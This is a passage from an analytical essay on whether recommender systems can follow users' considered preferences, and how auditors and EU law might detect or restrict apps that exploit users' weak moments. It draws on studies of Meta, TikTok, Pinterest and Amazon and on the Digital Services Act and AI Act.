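The formula has some odd effects. It counts a lasting change again each month, so a taste for opera that moved someone by only 0.5 would use up the same budget in eight months, even if she was glad of it. It also compares averages, so if an app was equally likely to move the shopper to 1 or to 7, her expected score would still be 4 and the measured influence would be zero.

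Choosing the baseline is harder than fixing the formula. For the shopper, it could be life without the app, an app that lists coats at random, or a shop with an honest assistant. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some settings, but for education they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. A good tutor changes pupils a great deal, so this baseline allows far more influence than one without any teaching. We would choose it because we approve of what good tutors do, which is a value judgement we could not derive from measuring preferences.

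Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. If the shopper's fondness for bargains would have climbed to 9 without intervention, an app that kept it at 4 would help her but break the limit, because the gap would be 5.

They combine the limit with other constraints, which they call meta-preferences, although designers would impose them whether or not a user shared them. One constraint requires the person to endorse the outcome at the end. On its own, this has the same weakness as letting the converted Bob judge, but the limit on influence restricts how far a system can go to win approval. Another forbids making the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. This is a reason to treat Bob and Diana differently, since conspiracy theories would probably give him many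 false beliefs and exercise wouldn't do that to her. The same constraint would also count against a feed that misled Farah about herself.

The constraint on false beliefs doesn't settle the shopper's case, because she knows what the coats are like and what they cost. Her baseline could be what she planned when she resolved to stop. But now that she enjoys hunting for bargains, she could reasonably ask why her earlier resolution should take priority over her current preferences.

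## Can a recommender be built to follow considered preferences?

Suppose a company decides that the late-night shopper's resolution should count for as long as she holds it. The company still needs a way to include the resolution in a ranking based on predicted taps. It could ask her about items she has just seen, give her a button to reject them, or let her set rules in advance. These designs differ in when she gives her input and how much the software has to guess.

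### Survey answers in the ranking

The smallest change to an existing recommender is to add predicted survey answers to the other predictions in the formula. Facebook does this for Reels, its short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains that the company asks randomly chosen users to answer a single question on a scale of one to five while they watch: "To what extent does this video match your interests?"

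Such answers are scarce. On the platform studied in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), people click on fewer than 2 percent of the questionnaires. Meta therefore trains a small model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Its inputs include the main ranking model's existing predictions, so it can learn which patterns of behaviour are associated with real interest. Videos then move up the ranking a little if predicted interest is high and down if it is low.

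The surveys showed that only 48.3 percent of the videos Meta's earlier rules of thumb identified as matching someone's interests actually did. The new model raised this to 63.2 percent. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ones fell by 6.84 percent. This is an improvement, though more than a third of the matches the model identifies are still wrong.

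The question also limits what the model can learn. The late-night shopper could truthfully answer that discounted coats match her interests very well. Meta asks people whether a post was "worth your time" and also uses the answers in its predictions, according to its *Ranking and content*. That question comes closer to asking for a reflective judgement, but people answer it in the middle of a session too.

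*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, all at Meta, proposes asking people how likely they are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they have just seen. They found that the answers predicted whether people came back the next day better than engagement or other survey questions did. That is a good reason for a company to use the question, but the shopper might well say that she is very likely to come back for more coats. Researchers writing for the Social Science Research Council describe a more ambitious project with Meta employees, which adjusts volunteers' Facebook feeds over time in response to their feedback.

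Pinterest looks for evidence of lasting value in users' behaviour. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2026) link the images that people save to their later visits to them, and use these links to promote images that people are likely to revisit. A second visit is better evidence of lasting value than a tap, but it may reflect habit. For example, the system would count it as a success if someone looked at the same saved coat every night.

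### What it costs to steer an algorithm by refusing

Users can try to train the algorithm without waiting for a survey, by ignoring what they don't want. Shirali uses a mathematical model to work out how much of a burden this is for them.

One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs are catchy and distracting. The music service earns more the longer she listens, and it can't tell at first what she wants. She decides on reflection whether to accept what the service offers, but impulse determines how long she then listens. If she accepts the singer's songs every time, the service has no reason to play anything else. Suppose she listens to an average of ten songs when she accepts the singer's music and five when she accepts calm music. Calm music then becomes the better choice for the service only if she accepts the singer's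 music less than half the time.

Refusing costs her something because she does enjoy the singer. Say that a spell of calm music is worth 10 to her and a spell of the singer is worth 8. In the simplest case, other fans of the singer never refuse, so a single refusal shows the service that she is different. She gives up 8 now and gains 2 on every later recommendation. It takes four later recommendations to make up the loss, so refusing pays only if she looks more than five recommendations ahead, counting the current one. Shirali calls this the critical horizon:

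> Critical horizon = b / (b − a)

Here b is the value to her of the item she would choose on reflection, and a is the value of the tempting one. Someone who looks less far ahead keeps accepting the singer and so serves the algorithm's goal instead of her own. If the singer were worth 9.5 to her, the horizon she needs would be 20, although she would also lose less by giving in.

A button can make this easier. Suppose that pressing it costs her 1 in time and effort. The press tells the service what she wants, so she no longer has to refuse the singer outright. She can accept him just under half the time, which is worth about 4 to her on average. The first step then costs her 5 instead of 8 (the 4 she misses plus the effort of pressing), and two and a half later recommendations make up for it. The horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. In general, it becomes

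> Critical horizon with a button = (b − sa + c) / (b − a)

where c is the cost of pressing the button and s is the share of tempting items she can accept without making them the better choice for the service. The press is informative because people who prefer the singer have no reason to make it. In this example, the button stops helping if pressing it costs more than 4.

The burden also depends on other users. If enough of them want calm music and refuse the singer, the service will start with calm music and nobody will have to make the change themselves. The burden is heavier for a person with unusual tastes.

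The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, that the algorithm correctly interprets their refusals, and that the reflective self decides whether to engage. The last assumption fits someone choosing music at her desk much better than it fits the shopper after midnight, who has trouble with that decision.

### Do the buttons work?

Ricks and McCrosky examined YouTube's user controls in a 2022 report for the Mozilla Foundation, *Does this button work?*, and described them as ineffective in the subtitle.

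A recent independent test of TikTok is more encouraging. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used automated accounts in TikTok's mobile app. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on its topic and skipping the rest. The topic made up 38 to 44.5 percent of these feeds. For accounts that skipped every video, cooking made up 8.5 percent of the feed and the other two topics 1.5 percent each.

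The researchers then copied each account's viewing history into new accounts, so that they could compare different behaviours from the same starting point. In a first test on cooking, the topic filled 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16 percent for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75 percent for accounts that pressed "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that for an account with no history. In fifteen further runs across the three topics, the button worked better than skipping in ten and about as well in five.

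The effect did not always last. When accounts that had been skipping their topic started watching it again, the topic returned in significant numbers in eleven of the fifteen runs, compared with five for accounts that had used the button. Kaplan and colleagues call this return a relapse. It happened least often with sports betting, where it would probably do the most harm.

A relapse isn't necessarily a fault in the recommender. Someone who starts watching cookery videos again may have changed her mind, and she would be annoyed if TikTok held her to the button she pressed last month. But someone who is trying to give up betting may have had one bad evening. Both people leave the same record, and neither has said which of their choices the recommender should follow.

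The button may also work less well for real users than it did for the automated accounts. It is hidden in the share menu or behind a long press, and few people would press it as persistently as a program does. Kaplan and colleagues stress that their results don't contradict users who say the button failed them. Such findings can also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests after three years and got markedly different results.

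TikTok also lets people refresh their feed and start again, which clears the record without changing the habit that produced it. This may not help for long, since a search and a few hundred videos were enough to fill the fresh accounts in the experiment with a topic.

### Interests that users can read and edit

Brown wants users to be able to control their recommenders. Most existing controls apply to single items, accounts the user follows or topics the platform has defined. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" goes further by showing people a list of their interests in ordinary words and letting them change it.

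Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe how Meta built a system that lets users add and remove interests. A language model reads a user's recent activity and proposes interests, such as painting or reality television. The software keeps a proposal only if at least three events in the user's history support it. If she adds an interest, the recommender looks for matching videos, raises them in the ranking for a while and can reserve places for them near the top. If she removes one, a filter holds back matching videos. The software stores her edits separately from its own inferences, and the edits take precedence until she changes them. This deals with the relapse problem, since watching a video no longer cancels an instruction.

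In a survey, 393 users judged about 88.5 percent of the listed interests accurate. The most common reason for rejecting one (41 percent of rejections) was that the user had watched such content without being interested in it. Another 29 percent of rejections were for passing interests. A system that relies on viewing history can hardly avoid these errors, but a readable list lets people correct them. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), which surveyed thousands of American users of a video platform, reports similar mistakes, including interests inferred from occasional viewing and interests that people no longer had.

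People in that survey rated how well a label summed up the videos they had watched and, separately, how interested they were in seeing more. The distinction matters for the shopper, who might want to delete "discounted coats" from her list even though the entry would be accurate.

Meta's measurements show that the edits have an effect. On the day people added interests, the average user got at least one matching video for 79.6 percent of the interests they added. Switching off all the special treatment for a random group lowered a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points, so the ordinary recommender would have supplied many of the matches anyway. One matching video is also an easy standard to meet. Matching content made up at least 5 percent of recommendations for 82.6 percent of users who had added interests, but a feed can reach that level with the usual ranking still choosing nearly all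 of it.

There is less evidence about removals. In a separate randomised test, Meta extended its filter to also demote videos similar to a removed interest. Removed interests then reappeared 11.8 percent less often on the same day than with the original filter alone. The original filter therefore missed some of these videos, and the extended one probably still does.

### Feeds made from a description

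A list of topics can't express everything people want from a feed, such as news without alarm or jokes without cruelty. Language models can judge posts against a written description, but people are poor at writing one. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the articulation gap and try to close it with an interview.

The system uses a language model to ask the user what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, then which qualities make a post welcome or unwelcome. After each answer, the user says how much it matters. The model turns the conversation into a detailed description, which the system uses in a separate step to score posts from the social network Bluesky.

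All participants first described a feed in their own words. Half then went through the interview, while the others rewrote their description with written guidance. Finally, each person compared the feeds from their first and second descriptions.

| Study | Second description | Preferred second feed | No preference | Preferred first feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, 102 people | Interview | 40% | 22% | 38% |
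| Early version, 102 people | Written guidance | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Main study, 400 people | Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Main study, 400 people | Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

In the early version, people approved the preferences the interview had drawn out, and they approved 67 percent of the posts in the resulting feed, compared with 60 percent in the first feed. Yet equal numbers preferred each feed. Only the main study found a significant preference for the interview feed.

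Popowski and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the interview collected many preferences without establishing which mattered most, so minor ones diluted the major ones. A short description at least puts the important things first. One participant had asked for positive posts that would help her enjoy life and learn things. Her interview produced a 170-word description that dwelt on the workings of high-fashion studios, and she preferred the first feed because it was more positive. The second explanation is that long descriptions could rule out so many posts that only poor ones were left. For the main study, the researchers added a question about which preferences mattered most and told the interviewer to avoid suggesting kinds of posts that hardly exist.

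These changes helped, but 29 percent of people still preferred the feed they had described without help, and some found the interview feed repetitive. The experiment also took place in a single session, and people may have guessed which feed they had worked harder on.

The result matters for any attempt to follow considered preferences, because someone can endorse every item on a list and still dislike what the list produces. Endorsing each item doesn't determine how to trade them off against each other. The interview may also have supplied some of the preferences, since participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions and sometimes copied and pasted them. After the interview, they rated the posts in both feeds more harshly than other participants did, perhaps because they had thought harder about what they wanted. This fits Slovic's account, in which people construct preferences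 when asked for them.

Some instructions shouldn't be traded off against a post's other qualities. Popowski and colleagues found that when a single step judged everything together, posts on a forbidden topic could still score well for their other qualities, so they now filter posts by topic first. *Bonsai* (2025), a similar system, blocks anything related to a "never show" topic but lets through a "show less often" post if it is especially relevant or good. The late-night shopper would need a "never show" rule, because the coats that tempt her most are probably very good bargains.

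### Feeds ranked by values

People can also choose broad values and leave the topics open. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which includes caring, achievement and pleasure. A language model judges which values each post expresses, and the user gives each value a positive or negative weight. In outline:

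> Score = Σ (user's weight for a value × how strongly the post expresses it)

If someone gives caring a weight of 2 and pleasure a weight of −1, a post that expresses both equally strongly still moves up, but one that expresses only pleasure moves down.

In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants were shown their own X feeds and asked to pick out the version re-ranked to follow their values. They could do this, but less well when they had adjusted many values at once. The new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average correlation of 0.06 across 188 feeds, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

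This shows that people can recognise the controls' effect, but not that they would rather read the result, and the feed elicitation study is a reason not to assume they would. Values are also too general to resolve some conflicts. The shopper may value both pleasure and self-control, and her weights wouldn't determine what the app should show her at midnight.

### Limits that hold until tomorrow

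Most of these controls let people change their minds instantly. This is usually good, but it means the shopper could remove coats from her interests at noon and restore them at half past midnight. The screen-time tool that Allcott and colleagues tested made people wait until the next day for a looser limit, and it reduced their use. The delay briefly holds people to the limit they set, even when they later want to break it.

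A recommender could apply the same delay to content. If the shopper asked not to be shown coats after midnight, the app could follow the rule at once but wait until morning before accepting a change to it. She could still search for a coat and buy one, because the rule would restrict only what the app recommends. Nobody else would have to decide whether her rule is wise. But she would have to set it herself, so it wouldn't help people who don't notice that they have a problem.

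Friction, such as ending autoplay or adding pauses, requires less of users. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, breaks help some users and slightly harm others, so a default that users can change seems better than a fixed rule. The choice of default matters a great deal because many people never open the settings.

Popowski and colleagues worry that people given control over their feeds might shut out all news or choose nothing but the equivalent of sweets. If someone chooses such a feed after calm and informed reflection, the choice is a considered preference, and a system designed to follow such preferences has no grounds for refusing it. A platform might still object for other reasons, such as the effect on public debate, but it would then be pursuing a different aim.

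### Who pays, and with what

Survey-trained ranking seems to benefit the platforms that use it. In Meta's test on Reels, total engagement rose by 5.2 percent and retention improved. Pinterest, which has more than 500 million users, gained 0.1 percent more active users by promoting images that people revisit. These results suggest that platforms need not choose between their users' judgement and their own income. They fit Kleinberg and colleagues' view that much of the problem comes from misreading what users want, which a company has good reason to correct.

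But companies tend to keep and publish designs that succeed commercially. If a platform chooses its survey questions by how well they predict return visits, it will favour questions where following people's judgement also raises its income. A question such as "Do you wish you had stopped earlier?" might reveal more about considered preferences but improve retention less.

Editable interests have a less certain effect. Among Instagram users who had added interests, people liked 11.55 percent of the videos that matched them and 9.90 percent of the others, but spent 10 percent less time on each matching video and skipped more of them early. The comparison wasn't randomised. People may be choosing subjects they value but find less gripping, or the software may be worse at finding good videos on newly added subjects. Either way, a company that judged the feature only by viewing time would be inclined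 to drop it. Meta has kept parts of the system running for more than a year.

Limits are the hardest to reconcile with advertising because they reduce use. A company might still gain from limits if they kept users who would otherwise delete the app, as users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model do when a visit is no longer worth it. It could also charge for them. Participants in the screen-time study gave up money to keep the tool, so some people would probably pay. But it seems perverse for a company to sell protection from a problem that its own ranking may have made worse.

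Such systems can also be slow and expensive to run. Popowski and colleagues' system used a large model, GPT-5, and took several minutes to rate the posts for one feed. Meta reduced the cost by training a small model to write its lists of interests. In one of Meta's benchmarks, a leading general-purpose model would have cost about 216 times as much to run as the small one.

The designs also differ in how much they reveal about a person. An interview about what someone wants from a feed and how she wants to feel while reading it can produce a far more intimate record than a log of taps. If it leaked, a readable list of interests would be easier for a stranger to understand than a vector. If the shopper explains that she is trying to stop buying coats because she can't control herself at night, she has told the company about a weakness that it might otherwise have needed months to infer.

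A recommender can sometimes follow a considered preference without knowing the reasons behind it. In survey-trained ranking, the platform asks a small sample of people one question and applies what it learns to everyone, mostly using data it already has. Following a user's rule, such as "no coats after midnight", requires even less information. The rule hints at a weakness, but the company can follow it without asking why the user made it or recording how often she would have given in.

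## How could an outsider tell that a recommender exploits its users?

Two shopping apps can sell the late-night shopper the same number of coats and still treat her differently. In this invented example, an auditor recruits 1,000 customers of App A and 1,000 of App B, all of whom say they are trying to stop buying clothes late at night. The shopper uses both apps and buys two coats from each. Each app sells its group 400 coats in a month, so the auditor can't tell the apps apart by sales alone. The auditor makes five further checks, with these results.

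| Check | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| What the ranking and staff bonuses reward | Purchases that customers keep and say they are glad of | Purchases within an hour of a recommendation |
| Coats as a share of recommendations after midnight, with and without signals of a weak moment | 12%, 11% | 45%, 15% |
| Coats as a share of next month's recommendations, for customers who regret their coats and similar customers who don't | 6%, 14% | 34%, 30% |
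| Customers who endorse a coat recommendation, before and after learning the reason for it | 72%, 69% | 66%, 24% |
| Effort needed to bring coats below 5% of recommendations | One instruction | 60 rejections over three weeks |

App A passes every check and App B fails them all. Real systems would rarely be so consistent, and any of these results could be misleading.

### What the company rewards

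To learn what a company rewards, the auditor needs its training objective, the weights in its ranking formula and its rules for bonuses. Some of this may be public, as X's weights are, but most is in internal documents.

An acceptable objective is weak evidence that a recommender treats its users well. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system's incentives depend on its whole training setup, including the data, and on how much it can influence people. A system that can barely influence its users gains little by trying to change them, but the same objective could become harmful once the system is better at persuasion. An auditor would therefore have to repeat the check as the software improves.

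Bonuses matter because the staff who earn them choose which version of the software to keep. If App B's written objective were "long-term customer value" but its managers earned bonuses for weekly sales, they would tend to keep whichever version sold the most that week. Most shops, including honest ones, reward sales, so App B's bonuses would be weak evidence of exploitation, but they would give an auditor a reason to look further.

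### Removing the signals of a weak moment

A recommender can respond to signs of compulsion or distress, such as frantic scrolling at one in the morning. To test for this, the company could remove those inputs for a random group of customers and compare their recommendations with everyone else's. Removing the time of day and tapping speed reduces coats from 45 to 15 percent of App B's midnight recommendations to the shopper, but hardly changes App A's recommendations.

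An outsider can test a recommender without altering the model by running two otherwise identical accounts and having only one behave like a person in distress. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) used simulated accounts to audit TikTok's recommendations about mental health.

An exploitative app can pass this check if other inputs carry the same information. For example, the model might infer a shopper's mood at midnight from the last five items she tapped, even without data on the time. An app can also fail the check because it responds to distress kindly. A video app that shows a helpline to someone who seems desperate would change its recommendations if it lost the signals of distress. The auditor therefore has to look at what the app shows in response to the signals, and ideally use an uplift estimate to see whether showing it changes what people buy.

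### Regret and endorsement

To check for regret, the auditor asks customers how they feel about their coats a week after buying them, then records what the app shows them over the next month. This requires linking survey answers to individual records. The auditor should compare regretful and satisfied customers who tapped on and bought similar things, because otherwise the regretful group may just contain the heaviest shoppers.

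If App B's model had no information related to regret, we would expect the app to show coats to both groups about equally often. It shows more to the regretful group, perhaps because its model uses a pattern that often accompanies regret, such as buying within seconds of seeing a discount. But the gap of four percentage points could also be due to chance if the shares vary a lot between customers. Some people may also report regret because they think a sensible person would.

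To check for endorsement, the auditor asks each customer whether she is happy to receive a recommendation, explains why she got it, and asks again. The explanation might be that she searched for a winter coat that morning, for App A, or that she often gives in at this hour, for App B. App B's drop from 66 to 24 percent suggests that many of its customers had accepted the recommendation only because they didn't know the reason for it.

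The check works only if the explanation is true, and Carroll and colleagues note that even designers don't fully understand what their models do. They also warn that asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can lead them to say yes, since people tend to agree with what a question suggests. App B's explanation might put customers off partly because any mention of tracking sounds sinister. The auditor could measure this effect by telling another group about equally close tracking with a harmless purpose, such as remembering their size. A less leading check would ask customers to predict what the app will show them and when. If they can't, its influence is more likely to be covert.

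### How hard it is to change what the system shows

Anyone with an account can count the actions it takes to stop a kind of recommendation. The shopper needs one instruction in App A and 60 rejections in App B.

The auditor should measure how hard it is for the user to move the app towards what she wants on reflection. Difficulty in the other direction may be something she asked for. For example, she might ask for a rule against midnight coats that she can't undo until morning, which would make App A harder to change at half past midnight.

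Measuring effort for large numbers of real users is more difficult. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, tried to do it with Amazon book ratings, using a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury had introduced in 2019 for film ratings. It is meant to capture how much effort a user must make to show that her preferences have changed. For each category of books and each period, the calculation starts with

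> c = Σ (relevance of the book to the category × the user's rating)

where relevance runs from 0 to 1. A value of c counts as high if it is more than two standard deviations above the user's recent average, and as low if it is more than two below. Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the values of c between a high and a later low.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader's limits for thrillers stay at 4 and 8. If her values are 9, 7, 6, 5 and 3, she goes from high to low with a barrier of 7 + 6 + 5 = 18. If they are 9, 6 and 3, the barrier is 6. If she drops straight from 9 to 3, she gets no score.

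Rystrøm started with about 51 million ratings made by about 15 million people from 1998 to 2018. Among people with more than 20 ratings, he found just over 50,000 who had changed their preferences by this definition, or about one in 300 of the original number. Their barrier grew by 1.8 percent a year, which comes to about 43 percent over 20 years. The model adjusted for how many ratings each person had made during the change and for differences between users and between categories. The results were similar when he left out the categories that fitted the model badly.

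The growth is consistent with a recommender that increasingly holds people to their old tastes, but Rystrøm says he has not found conclusive evidence of this. The data contain no recommendations, browsing or unrated purchases, and few observations from the early years. People rate books on Amazon partly to advise other shoppers, whereas MovieLens users rate films to get recommendations.

The measure also has deeper problems. A reader who slowly tires of thrillers gets a higher barrier than one who tires of them quickly, even if the recommender influenced neither. Even a one-star review raises c, because the formula adds up ratings. The data also exclude anyone the system kept from ever changing, so the measure would not detect a recommender that trapped all its users. A comparison with a bookshop that had no personalised recommendations would show whether Amazon's software contributed to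 the trend.

### Better understanding or better bait

When a new algorithm gets more clicks, it may have learned what people like or how to exploit their mistakes. Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, try to separate the two. They start from bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited capacity to weigh their options and are easily swayed by how a choice is presented. By their definition, a recommender manipulates a user if her preferences change while she uses it and the change brings the platform more revenue, whether or not anyone intended this.

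The first example is a choice between travel options. One is slow and cheap, another is fast and expensive, and the simulated user slightly prefers the fast one. A third option is slower and more expensive than the cheap one. Hardly anyone should want this decoy, but it makes the cheap option look good. When the fast option came first in the list, the average click rate was 25.6 percent per option, and half of all clicks went to the fast option. When the cheap option and its decoy were at the top, the click rate rose to 26.4 percent and the fast option's share of clicks fell to 24 percent.

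Much of that fall comes from moving the fast option down the list. In a second list, which had a middling option instead of a decoy, the same move cut the fast option's share from 45 to 21 percent but left the click rate unchanged, so the decoy explains the extra clicks.

The researchers then trained simulated users on records of real web searches. They defined a user's initial preference for an item as her chance of clicking on it when it is shown alone, and counted the items with the highest chances as her favourites. They compared a ranking by initial preference, the ranking that got the most clicks, found by trying every order, and three learning algorithms trained on an equal mix of data from those two rankings.

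| Ranking | Click rate | Share of clicks on favourites |
|---|---|---|
| By initial preference | 19.6% | 83.8% |
| For the most clicks | 23.2% | 55.0% |
| DeepFM | 20.1% | 74.7% |
| LambdaFM | 20.1% | 71.9% |
| SetRank | 20.3% | 72.9% |

The click-maximising order raised clicks by 18 percent, but far fewer of them went to favourites. SetRank, which accounts for how the items in a list affect one another, got more clicks than DeepFM, which scores each item separately, but a smaller share went to favourites. Algorithms trained on more data from the click-maximising ranking also generally got more clicks, with fewer of those going to favourites. Because this effect comes from the data, an auditor who read only the code would miss it.

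Zhu and colleagues combine the loss of favourites and the gain in clicks into a manipulation score, where 1 means no manipulation. LambdaFM scored 1.15 and SetRank 1.14, although SetRank got more clicks. Either part can raise the score on its own, so a ranking that is merely bad at finding favourites can look manipulative.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated repeated recommendations, using data from a game company. A system trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks had a click rate of 55.2 percent, compared with 43.8 percent for ranking by initial preference. The share of clicks on favourites fell from nearly 100 to 57 percent. On a scale from 0 to 1, users' favourites shifted by 0.77 under the trained system and by 0.65 under ranking by initial preference. A large shift therefore does not prove exploitation, and as Ashton and Franklin argue, users welcome some shifts.

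The researchers conclude that real users can be manipulated in these ways, but they tested simulated users trained on real records. Their method also requires the ranking model's raw output and the full catalogue, which outsiders rarely have.

For the late-night shopper, the audit's main weakness is how it defines initial preference. If App B showed her a single discounted coat at half past midnight, she would probably tap on it. The coat would then count as one of her favourites, and App B could pass the audit. To detect her problem, the auditor would need a better measure of what she wants than that tap, such as the answer she gives at noon after looking at her budget.

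### What test accounts and donated records can show

Test accounts let an auditor change one behaviour and hold everything else fixed. In a TikTok audit published in May 2026, Kaplan and colleagues copied one account's viewing history to new accounts. They recorded the data that the app sent to TikTok as the first account watched videos, altered it to look as if it came from the new accounts, and sent it again. To check that this worked, they compared the next 200 videos TikTok had lined up for each account. The amount of cooking content in the four copies' feeds was statistically indistinguishable from the amount in the original's, and far higher than in the feeds of three accounts with no history.

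The researchers could then attribute any difference beyond chance to how each copy behaved. One such difference would be topics returning more often after skipping than after "Not Interested". However, the language model that sorted the videos missed about a fifth of the cooking ones, so the feeds probably contained more cooking videos than the researchers counted.

An auditor could use the same method on App B by having one copied account tap on coats at noon and another tap on them after midnight. If the app showed more coats at night only to the second account, it would be responding to the time of day.

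In a larger audit, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments in three American states with accounts that had started on Democratic or Republican content. They found systematic differences in the partisan content the two kinds of account received. This is good evidence of what TikTok shows to accounts that behave in certain ways, but not of how many people behave like that.

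Test accounts also have no wishes, so they can't regret a video or endorse the reason for it. Donated data can help. Users request their records from a platform and give them to researchers, who can combine them with survey answers. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) cites two studies that paired donated TikTok data with surveys about addiction. The shopper's donated log could show how many coats she saw after reporting regret, if it includes everything the app displayed. It couldn't show what she would have seen if she had behaved differently, and people who donate their data may differ from those who don't.

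Neither method can establish intent, because different explanations can predict the same videos. When a topic returns to a TikTok feed, the company may have designed the system to win back lapsed viewers, the system may give extra weight to recent viewing, or the company may believe that people who start watching again have changed their minds.

An auditor could still look for signs of intent in the software without seeing inside it. Carroll and colleagues describe changing a system's circumstances to see whether it adapts to keep its influence. Suppose the shopper stops opening App B at night. If it starts sending her discounts at six in the morning, when she is also tired, its behaviour looks more like planning than a fixed pattern of showing coats after midnight. To learn what anyone at the company intended, the auditor would still need internal evidence, such as a memo in which staff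 discussed the midnight sales.

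## Where does the law draw the line?

Regulators can demand the memos and training objectives that outside auditors rarely see, but they still need a legal test to apply to them. Most current tests for recommenders depend on whether a design harmed someone or distorted a choice. A person can wish on reflection that an app had shown her something else without being able to prove harm or distortion.

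### Designs that distort a choice

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, bars platforms from running their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise "materially distorts or impairs" their ability to make "free and informed decisions". The Act doesn't define manipulation. Its recitals give examples of "dark patterns", such as repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice or making a service much harder to leave than to join. These are mostly tricks of layout and wording. Article 25 also applies to how a platform organises its interface, so a lawyer could argue that it covers ranking too, but the examples don't make clear whether it does.

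If the late-night shopper's app sells only its own coats, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act won't protect her, because such a shop isn't a platform under the Act. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the article also doesn't apply to practices already covered by data protection law or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. She would have to rely on the directive.

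The directive prohibits practices that fall short of the care expected of an honest trader and "materially distort" a consumer's economic behaviour. A practice does this if it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision and so causes her to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. An uplift model estimates the second of these effects. If the company finds that the midnight display adds nine percentage points to the chance of a purchase, it has already measured the effect that a court would ask about.

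An honest discount would also pass that half of the test, so the shopper's case would depend on whether the display impaired her ability to decide. The company could reply that she saw the coat and its true price. Courts normally judge such a practice by its effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and careful but, unlike the shopper, is not trying to stop buying coats.

The EU's AI Act contains a stricter ban, but with a higher threshold. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The technique must impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause "significant harm" or be reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that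 exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The words "or the effect" partly address the problem of software that finds a tactic nobody chose. In its non-binding 2025 guidelines, the Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its data or from human feedback even if its maker didn't intend it to. One of its examples is a game that studies each child's behaviour and times unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. By contrast, the Commission treats personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion when they are based on transparent algorithms, user preferences and user controls. This leaves open whether "preferences" means what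 people tap on or what they would ask for.

The shopper's case would probably fail both of the AI Act's tests. Her tiredness at midnight is not a vulnerability due to age, disability or economic situation, and buying one unwanted coat is not significant harm. Her case would be stronger if she were already in debt and the app had helped to push her deeper into it, since the Act's recitals cover harm that accumulates over time.

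### The right to a different ranking

Other parts of the Digital Services Act give people a choice even if no one has manipulated them. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and, if they offer several rankings, to let users switch easily at any time. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one ranking that does not use profiling.

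In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the non-personalised feeds on Facebook and Instagram easier to reach and to save users' choice of feed. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had complained that the apps switched people back to the personalised feed when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. The court reasoned that a setting that keeps reverting undermines users' freedom to choose. Meta said it would appeal.

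Under this reasoning, the design may not undo a decision someone has already made. But Article 38 offers a choice only between profiling and no profiling. The shopper may be happy for the app to learn her size and her taste in novels, but not the moments when she gives in, and the article doesn't entitle her to that option.

### TikTok's feed and its users' well-being

Under Article 34, the largest platforms must also assess "systemic risks", including serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being, and consider how their recommenders contribute to these risks. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures in response. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces both duties and used them against TikTok's feed in 2026.

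On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings about TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) says a constant supply of new videos puts users' brains into "autopilot mode", which may reduce their self-control. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. A TikTok spokesperson called this account "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

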